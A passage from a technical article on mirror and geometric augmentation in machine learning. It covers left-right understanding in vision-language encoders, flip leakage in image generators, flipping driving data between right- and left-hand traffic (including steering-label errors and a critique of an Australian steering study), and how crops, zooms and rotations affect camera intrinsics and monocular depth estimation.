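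The mirror-ranking test checks whether an encoder ranks a photograph above its mirror image for a caption such as "the mug is left of the table". A second run uses the opposite caption, because an encoder may score unflipped photographs higher whatever the caption says. One encoder, DFN-B, ranked the original higher 63.1% of the time with the correct caption and 62.1% with the wrong one. After correction for this bias, the ten encoders scored between 47.1% and 51.0%, none clearly different from chance.

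Yet a simple linear classifier trained on z⁻ identified the correct side for 77.1% to 99.0% of the photographs. If the encoders had been perfectly flip-invariant, z⁻ would have been zero and the classifier could only have guessed. Its length was small, about 0.05 compared with 1 for the whole embedding. Ordinary captions were poor at extracting the side from z⁻ because they pointed in almost unrelated directions. The researchers searched a million captions and still found a pair that worked for only one encoder, with a median accuracy of 67.8%.

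The classifier may have needed only the position of one object, because in these photographs the larger object stayed near the centre and the smaller one moved. When the researchers made artificial images in which two objects swapped places, nine of the ten embeddings no longer showed which was on the left. That information was still present in the encoders' features for separate patches of the image, but was lost in pooling, the step that combines those features into one embedding.

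Mostajabdaveh and Zhou don't report whether the public encoders were trained with flips, so we can't use their results to compare encoders trained with and without them. They also trained small models on 65,536 examples, made up of photographs and mirrored copies with "left" and "right" swapped in the captions. Average accuracy was 43.4% when each photograph and its mirrored copy were in different batches, and 49.5% when they were in the same batch. Correct captions were not enough to teach the relation at this scale. Rewritten captions helped the grounding model of Yi and colleagues, but that model also learned from boxes around the objects and combined image and text features before it answered.

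CLIP-style training can teach models left and right in a much simpler setting. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, used rows of ten pixels as images, with each object occupying one pixel. Captions for two objects had the form "X is on the left of Y". The models learned to match these captions to images, including for pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. Adding more kinds of object improved the results, but adding more arrangements of the same objects made little difference.

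Yamamoto and colleagues traced this ability to attention, the calculation that determines how much each position contributes to the embedding. In a simplified model, the main part of the attention score for position j is

(e_c + p_c)ᵀ W (e_j + p_j).

Here e_j represents the object at position j, p_j the position, and W contains learned weights. The subscript c marks an extra token that collects information for the whole image. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, one of which, e_cᵀWp_j, depends on the position but not on the object there. In one part of the network, this term rose steadily from left to right, so the object on the right received more attention, whatever it was. When the researchers removed this kind of term, accuracy at telling left from right fell to about 50%.

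All the two-object captions in their main experiment used "left of", so the models had to match the order of the names to the order of the objects. They didn't have to distinguish "left" from "right", which the public text encoders did poorly. This may be one reason the toy models succeeded, although the data and the tests differed in many other ways.

### Mirrored text and faces in generated images

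An image generator learns to produce pictures like those in its training set, so a false symmetry can appear in its output, a problem researchers call leakage. If a developer flips every training picture with probability 0.5 and the generator reproduces the augmented set perfectly, half its shop signs will have backwards lettering. If the captions were left unchanged, the generator would also respond to "a cup left of a plate" by putting the cup to the left or right of the plate equally often.

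Leakage is harder to notice in faces because a mirrored face looks ordinary. But flips still change how common each hair parting and gaze direction is, and the flip classifier appeared to use both cues on portraits.

Karras and colleagues studied leakage in generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020). In a GAN, a generator makes pictures and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. With too few real pictures, the discriminator memorises them and stops giving the generator useful feedback. Augmenting only the real pictures adds variety, but the generator must then imitate the transformed versions too.

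Their method transforms both real and generated images before the discriminator receives them. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), this is "non-leaking" if one can tell from the augmented sets alone whether the original sets are equal.

For flips, suppose a share a of real signs and a share g of generated signs have lettering the right way round. After the software flips both sets with probability q, these shares become

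q + (1 − 2q)a and q + (1 − 2q)g.

For any q below 0.5, the two shares are equal only if a = g, so a perfect discriminator still penalises a generator that makes too many backwards signs. At q = 0.5, both shares are 0.5 whatever the generator produces, because the original orientation is unrecoverable. The difference between the shares shrinks well before q reaches 0.5. If all real signs are correct and 10% of generated ones are backwards, the shares differ by 8 percentage points after augmentation at q = 0.1, but by only 2 at q = 0.4. With limited data, a real discriminator could miss a difference that small.

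The method uses 18 transformations and automatically adjusts their probability based on how much the discriminator is overfitting. Karras and colleagues compared it with balanced consistency regularisation, which penalises the discriminator when its outputs for a picture and a transformed copy differ. The penalty also makes the discriminator less likely to reject transformed pictures from the generator. When they used this regularisation with small shifts on 5,000 portraits, the generator reproduced the shifts, and the average of 10,000 generated faces was visibly blurred. They concluded that the regularisation should be limited to symmetries that benefit the training data, and considered flips "often acceptable".

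Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in steps, normally have no discriminator to compare two augmented sets. They learn directly from the augmented pictures, so a model that reproduces its training set perfectly will mirror a share q of its output, even when q is well below 0.5. In principle, developers can prevent this by adding an input that marks flipped pictures during training, like the tag in the two-armed robot system described earlier, and setting it to "unflipped" when generating images.

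## Moving between right-hand and left-hand traffic

Drivers keep right in the United States and left in Australia, so a mirrored photograph of an American road resembles an Australian one, with the car in the left lane and oncoming traffic passing on its right. A developer with many recordings from one country and few from the other may want to flip the larger set to make up for the shortage.

But a flip also reverses things that face the same way in both countries, and it leaves colours and units unchanged even where these differ.

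| Part of the scene | Flipped American road | Real Australian road |
|---|---|---|
| Lane the car keeps to | Left | Left |
| Oncoming traffic | Passes on the right | Passes on the right |
| Direction of roundabouts | Clockwise | Clockwise |
| Motorway exits | Mostly on the left | Mostly on the left |
| Turn that crosses oncoming traffic | Right turn | Right turn |
| Lettering on signs, number plates and the road | Backwards | Readable |
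| Line between opposing lanes | Usually yellow | Usually white |
| Speed limits | Backwards numerals, in miles per hour | Readable numerals, in kilometres per hour |
| Turns at a red light | Left turns are usually legal | Left turns are legal only where a sign permits them |
| Two cars meeting at an unmarked crossroads | The car on the right goes second | The car on the left goes second |

Flipping is correct for the first five rows and wrong for the others. The last row is the easiest to overlook. At an unmarked crossroads, drivers in both countries generally give way to a car on their right, whichever side of the road they drive on, but in flipped recordings they give way to a car on their left. A model trained on these recordings would pull out in front of a car that has priority.

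Some rules vary even within a country. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, point out that New York City bans right turns on red, while San Francisco allows them. Mirroring can't supply these local rules. Sign designs also need separate treatment, as the German traffic signs showed.

### Random flips and whole-dataset flips

Random flips at q = 0.5 teach a model both conventions, because half the training images show the original country and half show a mirrored version of it. The convention is often visible in the image, since the camera moves with the car and captures its lane, the markings and the oncoming traffic. A network can then learn to keep right in one kind of image and left in the other.

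The difficulty comes when the picture doesn't reveal the convention, as on the wide, unmarked road described earlier. Suppose American drivers keep 1.8 m to the right of its centre, and a model learns to predict the car's position, with distances to the right counted as positive. In the augmented data, a share 1 − q of these examples has the label +1.8 m and a share q has −1.8 m. With squared error, the best prediction is again the average,

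1.8(1 − 2q) metres.

This is 1.08 m at q = 0.2 and zero at q = 0.5, which puts the car in the middle of the road. Training with absolute error, the distance between prediction and label, favours the median instead, which stays at 1.8 m for every q below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every position from one lane to the other gives the same average error, so training does not favour the correct one. The same ambiguity can arise when a car turns at an empty junction and has to choose a side of the new road.

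Flipping the whole dataset (q = 1) avoids this conflict because every example then follows the same convention. The flip is reversible, so the data keep all their information about left and right. But the errors in the lower half of the table now appear in every example where they can occur. This method suits a model meant only for the other country, whereas random flips produce a model with no preference for either side.

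Developers can also flip only the recordings from one country so that all their data follow the same convention. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) does this with maps from nuPlan, a driving dataset from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Only Singapore has left-hand traffic, so the method mirrors the Singapore scenarios to make them right-hand. It then changes the orientation of the road edges but keeps the orientation of the lanes.

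The extra step is probably necessary because a map can store a road edge as an ordered list of points, with the road always on the same side of the line. Mirroring moves the road to the other side, and reversing the order of the points corrects this. A lane's orientation gives the direction of travel, which mirroring leaves correct. Maps of this kind contain no lettering to reverse, but the traffic rules that drivers followed can still be wrong after mirroring.

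### Steering angles, commands and side cameras

In *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning*, Samak, Samak and Kandhasamy (2020) trained small networks on recordings of human driving to steer a simulated car from camera images. On two of their three courses, they flipped images from the central camera with probability 0.5 and negated the steering angle for each flipped image, as described earlier. This balanced the numbers of left and right turns, which were unequal because the car had mostly gone round the track in one direction.

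Models that predict a path need a similar correction. A point 2 m to the right and 10 m ahead becomes a point 2 m to the left and 10 m ahead. If the model receives navigation commands, "turn left" must become "turn right". Speed, throttle and braking stay the same.

Samak and colleagues turned off flips for their mountain course, where the car had to keep to its lane. Flipping an image would have shown the car in the other lane, and negating the steering angle wouldn't have changed that. Random flips are therefore unsuitable for a model that must keep to one side, even when the steering labels are correct.

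They also tested the trained cars in the opposite direction around each course. The cars drove without human intervention for about 97% of the lap on the simple track and 91% on the track with traffic cones, but only 73% on the mountain course, where training did not use flips. The mountain course was also the most demanding, so the lower score may have nothing to do with flips.

Side cameras complicate the labels. Their images show a network what the road looks like when the car has drifted from its path, without anyone having to drive off course to record them. Training treats an image from the left camera as though it came from the central one, so the car seems to be too far left, and the label includes a correction to the right.

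In the setup of Samak and colleagues, each side camera was 0.95 m from the centre, and the correction was meant to bring the car back over 10 m. On a straight road this gives

arctan(0.95 / 10) ≈ 5.4°.

If positive angles mean steering right, a left-camera image is labeled +5.4° when the driver was going straight. Flipping the image makes the car appear too far right, so the correct label is −5.4°. But if the software negates the driver's angle of zero and then adds the left camera's usual correction, the label is still +5.4°. This 10.8° error trains the network to steer further away from its path.

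Samak and colleagues avoided this by leaving side-camera images unflipped. One could also add the correction before reversing the sign, or treat a flipped left-camera image as a right-camera image. A car that uses several cameras at once also needs its left and right views swapped after flipping, like the wrist cameras of the two-armed robot described earlier.

### A test on Australian highways

In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) tested whole-dataset flipping on footage from real roads. They trained PilotNet, a fairly simple network, and the deeper ResNet to predict a steering angle from a camera image. The American data came from a driving dataset released by NVIDIA. For Australia, they selected just over five hours of highway driving in Queensland, then chose 30,000 frames with varied steering so that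 long straight stretches didn't dominate. They cropped out the sky and reduced these frames to 200 by 66 pixels.

The researchers compared four training strategies. They trained one network on the American images and another on flipped copies, both for 50 passes through the data. The other two strategies started from these networks and trained them for 15 more passes on Australian images, a step known as fine-tuning. The table gives the mean squared error (MSE), where lower is better, and a figure the researchers label "correlation".

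| Training data | PilotNet, MSE | PilotNet, "correlation" | ResNet, MSE | ResNet, "correlation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 343.59 | −0.18 | 359.57 | 0.12 |
| Flipped American | 930.03 | −0.47 | 824.27 | −0.55 |
| American, then Australian | 4.17 | 0.22 | 4.18 | 0.52 |
| Flipped American, then Australian | 3.51 | 0.44 | 3.88 | 0.55 |

Training on flipped images alone gave the largest errors. But after fine-tuning, the networks that had started with flipped images had the lowest errors, 15.8% lower for PilotNet and 7.2% lower for ResNet than those of the networks that had started with the original images.

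Mehraban and colleagues argue that flipping exposed the networks to left-hand lanes but also to backwards signs and other misleading details. They think fine-tuning then corrected the resulting mistakes while preserving what the networks had learned about left-hand lanes. This is plausible, but their numbers also fit a simpler explanation for the poor result before fine-tuning.

### Whether the steering labels changed sign

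Mehraban and colleagues describe flipping the images horizontally but don't mention negating the steering angles. If the angles kept their original signs, left bends in the flipped images were labelled with steering angles for right bends. A network trained on these labels would tend to steer the wrong way on unflipped Australian roads, and its predictions would correlate negatively with the correct angles. The correlations were negative for both networks trained only on flipped images, at −0.47 and −0.55.

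Backwards signs don't explain the negative values as well, because confusing details should bring the correlation between the predicted and correct angles closer to zero. Most lettering would also be hard to read in an image only 66 pixels high.

Still, the missing sign change is only an inference. PilotNet had a correlation of −0.18 after training on unflipped American images, so a weak negative value can arise without a flip. The success of fine-tuning doesn't show whether the sign was changed either, because a network could learn to find lane lines from images with the wrong steering labels, then learn the correct direction from the Australian data.

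Even if the signs were wrong, this would account for only a small part of the error of 930. The rest of the explanation requires an estimate of how much the Australian steering angles varied. If r is the correlation between predictions and correct angles, and V is the variance of the correct angles, then

MSE ≥ V(1 − r²).

The inequality holds because a correlation of r leaves a share 1 − r² of the variance unexplained, even after the best possible rescaling of the predictions. For the best PilotNet,

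V ≤ 3.51 / (1 − 0.44²) ≈ 4.35.

This assumes that the "correlation" figures are true correlations and that every network was tested on the same images. Always predicting the average angle would give an MSE equal to V, which is at most 4.35. The best PilotNet therefore had an MSE at most about 19% lower than this constant guess. The PilotNet fine-tuned from the original American images had an MSE of 4.17, which is at most about 4% lower.

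This estimate is uncertain because the study's text describes the same PilotNet figures as slopes of lines fitted to the predicted and correct angles. If they are slopes of the predicted angle against the correct one, a similar calculation gives a looser limit of about 6.9 for V. The best PilotNet's error could then have been up to about 49% lower than that of the constant guess. Either way, the drop from 930 to 3.51 greatly overstates the improvement, because a program that ignored the road could have achieved most of that drop.

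The two PilotNets without fine-tuning were far worse than a constant guess, with MSEs at least 79 and 213 times as large if V was at most 4.35. Their predictions varied by tens of degrees on highways that needed only slight steering. Reversing the sign of every prediction from the flipped network would have reduced its MSE only from 930 to about 810, assuming that the average angles were close to zero. Differences in cameras, vehicles, road types or the scale of the steering data could all have contributed to the gap between 344 and 930, so the gap is poor evidence about the effect of the traffic side.

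The smaller gap after fine-tuning is more relevant, and it was in the same direction in both networks. But Mehraban and colleagues report one score per strategy, with no repeated training runs to show how much scores vary by chance. They don't say how they split the Australian frames between training and testing. If neighbouring frames from the same drive were in both sets, the fine-tuned networks may have scored higher than they would on a new road. They also didn't train a network on the Australian frames alone, which would have shown how much the American images helped.

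### Where the networks directed their attention

Mehraban and colleagues also used saliency maps to compare the influence of the left, centre and right parts of the image, divided at the lane lines. For PilotNet, the left part accounted for 25% of the influence after training on American images and 41% after fine-tuning. Training on flipped images before fine-tuning raised this share to 53%, which the researchers consider a better adaptation to left-hand traffic.

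But the share of attention on the left was highest, at 75%, in the PilotNet trained only on flipped images, which had the largest steering error. ResNet showed the same pattern, with 65% on the left in its worst version and 52% in its best. More attention to the left therefore doesn't mean better driving in left-hand traffic. Mehraban and colleagues suggest that the flipped-only network overcompensated and needed a better balance, but they had no independent standard for what that balance should be.

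The test also covered only highways, where drivers mainly follow a lane. It left out junctions and roundabouts, where the traffic side matters most. The networks predicted steering angles for recorded images and never controlled a car, so a small error couldn't move the car out of its lane and change the next image.

### Mirroring the camera image during use

Mirroring can also happen while the car is driving, with no new training. Software flips each camera image from an Australian road, gives it to a model trained in America, and reverses the predicted steering angle. If f is the American model and F is the flip, the converted model is

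g(x) = −f(Fx).

Suppose an Australian road bends left. In the mirrored image, the car is in the right lane of a road that bends right. The American model steers right, and reversing its steering output turns the real car left. If a model predicts a path, its sideways distances must be reversed. Navigation commands and turn signals must also be switched between left and right.

In theory, this gives the same result as training on a fully flipped dataset with correct labels, as long as the training method treats left and right alike. To check the experiment of Mehraban and colleagues, one could therefore run their original American network on mirrored Australian images and compare its predicted angles with the correct ones, before and after reversing the sign of the predictions. If the unreversed predictions behaved like those of the flipped-only network, that would support the idea that the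 flipped-only network's training labels had kept the wrong sign.

These are geometric arguments, and a real car would still need testing. Mirroring reverses speed limit and stop signs, but the model was trained on readable ones. A separate sign reader could use the original image, but its output would have to be passed to the steering model in a form that model can use. At an unmarked crossroads, a car approaching from the right appears on the left in the mirrored image. The American model was trained on roads where the driver on the left is expected to wait, so it may drive on when it should stop.

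The car isn't symmetrical either. If the camera is 10 cm to the right of the car's centre, the mirrored view appears to come from a camera 10 cm to the left. A model trained with the original mounting would misjudge the car's position by 20 cm. Maps and other sensor data also need mirroring, or they will not match the camera image.

### Tests between Boston and Singapore

Several studies use nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, to test models on traffic that drives on the opposite side of the road from their training data. But the two cities also differ in road layout. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) contrasts Boston's grid-like roads with Singapore's curved intersections. If a model trained in one city does badly in the other, the road layout may contribute as much as the traffic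 side.

*Learning Road Scene-level Representations via Semantic Region Prediction* (2023) describes a model that predicts where a driver intends to go and was trained on right-hand traffic. It made errors on nuScenes that the researchers link partly to left-hand traffic. It also failed at empty four-way intersections, where the image gave few clues to the driver's intention.

*Towards Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations* (2024) tests classifiers that recognise a car's actions from a description of how objects in the scene relate to each other. Classifiers trained on data from Singapore and tested on data from Boston had a recall of 67% to 99.5% for steering right and 57% to 89% for steering left. When trained on Boston and tested on Singapore, they had a recall of 71% to 99% for steering right and 72% to 93% for steering left.

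Recall is the share of real cases that a classifier finds. Each of these classifiers learned one action separately, and a classifier that accepted everything would have a recall of 100%, so high recall alone doesn't show that the classifiers adapted well.

A model that receives a detailed map may not need to learn which side of the road to drive on. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained driving models in simulation without recordings of human driving. The models receive the lane layout and the positions of other road users, not camera images. The map also gives each lane's direction, and the simulator penalises driving against it.

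A model trained only on nuPlan's American cities had a realism score of 0.747 in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for a model whose training also included Singapore. The score measures how closely simulated traffic matches real traffic, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each figure comes from only about 100 scenarios, but a model that had just memorised "keep right" should have done much worse.

The simulated cars started from recorded positions, so they were already on the correct side. The result shows that a model can follow lanes in an unfamiliar traffic system when its input includes each lane's direction. A camera-based model must infer this from the image, which is harder on an empty road.

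### Giving the model its location

Zhu and colleagues trained AnyD, a camera-based model that takes the name of the city as an extra input. It predicts where the car should be at five moments over the next 2.5 seconds. Its training data covered 11 cities, and Singapore was the only one with left-hand traffic. The city input lets the model plan for left-hand traffic in Singapore and right-hand traffic elsewhere, even when two roads look alike.

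The table compares AnyD with models that didn't receive the city as an input. It gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions, where lower is better.

| Model | Singapore | Average of 11 cities |
|---|---|---|
| AnyD, with the city | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| The same researchers' planner, without the city | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| TCP, without the city | 1.01 | 1.22 |
| CILRS, without the city | 1.02 | 1.27 |

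AnyD had the best average, but two ordinary models did slightly better in Singapore. Their training included Singapore, and the camera images usually showed which side the car was on. This test gives little reason to think a camera model needs the traffic side as a separate input. However, it compares predictions with recorded drives, so it may miss the rare moments when a car has to choose a side.

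When the researchers trained without pooling the cities' recordings, AnyD's error in Singapore was 0.82, compared with 0.95 for a version without its location method. This suggests that how much the city input helps also depends on how training combines the data.

They also changed the city input while keeping the image the same. The model focused more on the middle and right of the image with the Boston setting, and more on the left with the Singapore setting. The input clearly affected the model, but the attention maps in the Australian study show why this doesn't prove better driving.

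In a simulator, Zhu and colleagues converted one of three towns to left-hand traffic and made road users in another more aggressive. Their model, AnyD, had a driving score of 0.50, compared with 0.36 for a model without a city input. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for violations and covers all three towns, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the switch to left-hand traffic.

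According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an unofficial guide to the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, older versions of the system's model took the traffic side, left-hand or right-hand, as an input. This input can settle which side traffic uses when the road itself is ambiguous, but the model must first learn from examples what each setting means.

### Wayve's experience in several countries

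Wayve, a self-driving company based in London, offers the clearest industry example of a change from left-hand to right-hand traffic. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International relayed the company's report that its model had adapted to American roads after 500 more hours of driving data, collected over eight weeks. Wayve said that performance was approaching its UK level, and that training on British, American and German data together improved results in every region more than local data alone.

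Those 500 hours also covered American signs, motorway merging and right turns on red, so they don't show how much training the change of side alone required. The model also built on its earlier British training. The account suggests that real recordings from each traffic system can improve a model's driving in the other, whereas flipped recordings would have taught the mirrored version of each local rule.

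Later accounts describe much wider use. Cambridge's Department of Engineering says that a single Wayve model drove in 90 cities in 90 days across Europe, North America and Japan. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, says that the company's technology has driven in more than 500 cities without adjustments for each one, and that its training data comes from more than 70 countries. The model could have learned both traffic conventions from other places, so a new city didn't necessarily require it to drive on an unfamiliar side of the road.

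UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reports Wayve's statement that its system completed its first drives in Japan on the first day, without maps or re-engineering. The signs and streets were different from those in London, but traffic keeps left in both Japan and the UK.

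## Camera height, horizon and depth

A camera fixed to a car records every frame from nearly the same height and angle. The horizon crosses the picture at almost the same row each time, and the further away a vehicle is, the higher its tyres appear in the picture. A network trained on such pictures can therefore estimate a vehicle's distance from its vertical position alone. Horizontal flips preserve this cue because they keep every pixel in its row. Rotations, vertical flips and vertical shifts disturb it, and rescaling changes how many pixels correspond to a given distance.

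### Distance from position on flat ground

In the pinhole model, the standard simplified description of a camera, a point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears at

column c_x + fX/Z and row c_y + fY/Z.

The image centre (c_x, c_y) is the pixel straight ahead of the lens, and it may lie slightly off the middle of the picture. The focal length f is measured in pixels. These numbers are the camera intrinsics, which relate pixels to directions in space.

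Suppose the camera is level and C metres above a flat road. Every point on the road then has Y = C, so it appears fC/Z pixels below the image centre. This offset shrinks towards zero as Z grows, which puts the horizon at row c_y. If y is the row where a tyre touches the road and y_h is the row of the horizon, then

y − y_h = fC/Z, and therefore Z = fC / (y − y_h).

KITTI, a widely used collection of driving recordings from Germany, uses a camera with a focal length of about 720 pixels, mounted about 1.65 m above the road. With these values, a tyre 60 pixels below the horizon is 720 × 1.65 / 60 = 19.8 m away.

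The estimated distance depends heavily on the horizon's position. If the horizon is 10 pixels higher or lower than assumed, the offset is 70 or 50 pixels and the distance is 17.0 m or 23.8 m. Tilting this camera by only 0.8° moves the horizon that far. The same error has a larger effect at longer range. For a car at 40 m, it changes the estimate to 29.9 m or 60.3 m.

Apparent size gives a second estimate. If a car is A metres tall and covers a pixels from top to bottom, its distance is Z = fA/a. This requires the car's real height but not the height of the camera or the position of the horizon. Setting the two estimates equal removes both Z and f:

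A/C = a / (y − y_h).

At any distance, a car 1.5 m tall filmed from a height of 1.65 m covers 91% of the image rows between its tyres and the horizon. Real footage from one camera always has this relationship between a car's size and its position in the image, but careless augmentation can break it.

### What rotations, vertical flips and shifts destroy

A vertical shift moves the car and the horizon together, so the correct distance stays the same. But after random shifts of up to 10 pixels either way, a tyre in the row that originally corresponded to 19.8 m may be anywhere from 17.0 m to 23.8 m away. The network then has to find the horizon in every picture or rely on the car's apparent size. For a rigidly mounted camera, this removes the tyre's row as a useful cue to distance, especially when a lorry or a hill hides the horizon.

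Rotation tilts the horizon. A 5° rotation about the image centre moves a point 300 pixels to one side up or down by 26 pixels. A tyre at that point that was 60 pixels below the horizon ends up 86 or 34 pixels below the image centre, and a network that computes depth as if the horizon were level would estimate 13.8 m or 35.3 m. The correct depth, measured along the camera's axis, is still 19.8 m, so the label remains correct but the original relation between depth and image row no longer holds.

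A vertical flip puts the road at the top of the picture, so nearby road appears above distant road. A car camera never records this, so the symmetry is what Wang and colleagues call extrinsic. The network can usually infer the picture's orientation from the sky and the road surface, but it has to learn a second rule for distance that it will never need.

These transformations are useful when the camera moves. If drivers re-mount a dashcam with an error of up to 2°, the horizon can shift by 25 pixels, and training with shifts of that size prepares the network for this. Small rotations prepare it for a loose bracket or a leaning motorcycle, and larger ones for tilted phones. *Breaking the Horizontal Prior* (2026) tested depth networks on images tilted by up to 15°, 45° and 90°, and found that accuracy fell substantially as the tilt grew. It attributes the drop to the rarity of tilted pictures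 in training data. The metric version of *Depth Anything 3* (2025), which estimates depth in metres, was trained with quarter-turns in either direction, but only 5% of the time, which kept upright pictures dominant.

### Changing the labels and intrinsics with the image

An augmented picture behaves like a picture from a different camera, so the intrinsics have to change with the pixels.

| Transformation | New focal length | New image centre | Change to labels in 3D |
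|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | f | (W − 1 − c_x, c_y) | Sideways positions, sideways speeds and turning directions reverse |
| Vertical flip | f | (c_x, H − 1 − c_y) | Up and down reverse |
| Rotation about the image centre | f | Unchanged | Sideways and vertical positions rotate, depth stays the same |
| Crop with its top-left corner at (u, v) | f | (c_x − u, c_y − v) | None |
| Rescaling by a factor s | s·f | (s(c_x + ½) − ½, s(c_y + ½) − ½) | None, if the model receives the new focal length |

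The halves in the last row appear because whole-number coordinates refer to the middle of a pixel.

Suppose a 640-pixel-wide image has its optical centre at column 310. Flipping the image moves it to column 329. If the software flips the image but keeps the old value, every calculated sideways position is off by 19 pixels, which is 0.53 m for a car 20 m away. Sideways speeds and turning rates must also change sign, like the steering angles discussed earlier.

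A stereo pair consists of two cameras side by side, and depth is calculated from the difference between a point's columns in the two pictures. If the cameras are B metres apart, a point at depth Z appears fB/Z pixels further right in the left camera's picture than in the right camera's. For cameras half a metre apart and a car at 20 m, the difference is 18 pixels. Mirroring both pictures changes it to −18, which no object in front of the cameras could produce. The software must also swap the pictures, so that the mirrored right picture becomes the new left one and the difference is 18 again.

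Zooming is the easiest change to overlook because the result looks like an ordinary photograph. Suppose a 640-pixel-wide image is cropped to its middle 512 columns and the same fraction of its rows, then enlarged to its original size. This zooms the image by a factor of 1.25 and raises the focal length from 720 to 900 pixels. A 1.5 m tall car at 20 m grows from 54 to 67.5 pixels, and the distance from its tyres to the horizon grows from 59.4 to 74.25 pixels. A model that still assumes a focal length of 720 pixels calculates a distance of 16 m instead of 20 m from either measurement, so comparing the two does not reveal the error.

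After zooming an image by a factor of 1.25, the developer can give the model the new focal length and keep a car's depth label at 20 m, or keep the old focal length and change the label to 16 m. The second option slightly distorts the scene. Noor and Arifin (2026) point out in *Zoom In, Scale Out* that a zoomed photograph is pixel-for-pixel identical to an unzoomed photograph of the same scene squashed along the viewing direction. Dividing every depth by 1.25 keeps the car's width and height but shortens it from 4.5 m to 3.6 m.

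### Which cues depth networks use

A network might estimate depth from an object's position in the image, its size or both, and which it uses determines which augmentations affect it. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested this on MonoDepth, a network trained on KITTI. They cut objects, mostly cars, out of some pictures and pasted them into others as if they were up to three times as far away. In one set of pictures, both the object's size and the row where it touched the road changed with distance, while in each of the other two sets only one of these changed.

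With both position and size as cues, MonoDepth's estimates stayed close to the correct relative distance. With position alone, it slightly overestimated the distance and its estimates varied more. With size alone, it detected no change in distance.

The researchers then checked whether MonoDepth located the horizon or assumed a fixed one. They fitted a line to the road in each estimated depth map and extended it to infinite distance to find the horizon the map implied. Across 1,892 ordinary KITTI pictures, the implied horizon moved by 0.60 pixels for each pixel of real movement. The real horizon varied by only about 10 pixels either way, so measurement errors could have lowered that figure. In a second test, they cropped 194 pictures at seven heights, shifting the horizon by up to 30 pixels. The implied horizon then moved by 0.71 pixels for each pixel of shift.

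MonoDepth corrected for only part of the tilt. If the same partial correction applied to the camera in the earlier example, a 10-pixel shift would leave an error of 2.9 pixels, and the estimated distance to the car at 19.8 m would become 18.9 m or 20.8 m, depending on the direction of the shift. Van Dijk and de Croon found a similar partial correction for rotated pictures.

A network can use position to estimate the distance of objects absent from its training data, since it doesn't need their real size. MonoDepth gave plausible distances for pasted triangles, but it failed to detect a fridge and a dog until the researchers added a dark shadow beneath them. It seemed to need a strong edge where an object met the road. All these results come from one network and one dataset with a fixed camera, and later work found that other networks weight the cues differently.

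### Keeping size and position consistent

Monocular 3D detectors draw a 3D box around each vehicle from a single picture. *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Lian, Ye and colleagues, 2021) reports that developers of these detectors long used only flips and colour changes, because other augmentations made the 3D labels wrong. Lian, Ye and colleagues repeated the pasting experiment with two detectors, M3D-RPN and CenterNet. The estimated depth responded to both cues, and more strongly to size.

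Rescaling the pictures lowered average precision (AP) for easily visible cars in KITTI from 54.3 to 31.3 for M3D-RPN and from 49.9 to 23.3 for CenterNet. Errors in estimated depth caused the drop. When the researchers replaced every estimate except depth with the correct value, AP on the rescaled pictures was still only 34.8 and 27.3. When they instead kept only the estimated dimensions or only the estimated position in the picture, AP was about 98.

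They then turned four such changes into augmentations with matching labels:

- Rescaling by 0.8 to 1.2, with the network trained to predict Z/f instead of Z.
- Cropping away a quarter of the picture and filling the gap with black, so that objects stay in their original rows.
- Moving the camera forwards or backwards by up to 5 m, using a second network's depth estimates to redraw the scene.
- Pasting in cars at new distances, with the size and the row calculated from the two distance formulas.

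The first method works because its target, Z/f, equals A/a, which depends only on the car's real and apparent height. In the zoom example, the enlarged car's target is 20/900, which equals the 16/720 target of an equally tall car 16 m from the original camera. Cars that look the same therefore get the same label. In use, the software multiplies the prediction by the real focal length to get the depth.

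The table gives AP for moderate-difficulty cars in KITTI's validation set. "Ordinary" augmentation included flips with 3D labels, but used rescaling, cropping and pasting only to train the detector's 2D outputs.

| Augmentation | M3D-RPN | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| Ordinary | 11.3 | 13.5 |
| With consistent rescaling | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| With consistent cropping | 14.4 | 16.0 |
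| With camera movement | 14.6 | 15.1 |
| With consistent pasting | 15.9 | 15.5 |
| All four | 16.2 | 17.2 |

The four augmentations helped more when the test pictures came from a different camera. They raised the car score of a CenterNet trained on KITTI and tested on nuScenes from 10.2 to 19.4. For a CenterNet trained on nuScenes itself, which has far more labelled pictures than KITTI, they raised the overall score only from 33.2 to 34.5.

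These comparisons don't isolate the effect of correct labels, because the consistent versions also gave the 3D outputs more varied training data. Lian and colleagues didn't train the 3D outputs on rescaled pictures with unchanged depths, so they didn't measure the harm from wrong labels.

### Standard cameras and supplied intrinsics

Predicting Z/f is one way to make pictures from different cameras comparable. A related method converts all labels to those of an imaginary standard camera, often called a canonical camera. *Depth Anything 3* multiplies each depth by 300/f, so a car at 20 m gets the label 8.3 m if the focal length is 720 and 6.7 m if it is 900. Multiplying the model's prediction by f/300 then recovers the real distance.

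Another option is to rescale the pictures and leave the depths unchanged. *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (2026) resizes all its training pictures to a single focal length. To match a focal length of 720, for example, a picture taken at 900 would shrink to 80% of its width and height. *Depth Any Camera* (2025) extends the idea to fisheye and 360-degree cameras by redrawing every picture on a grid of horizontal and vertical angles, like the longitude and latitude lines on a world map. Its augmentation also varies the camera's tilt, so that ordinary pictures cover parts of the grid that only very wide lenses normally reach.

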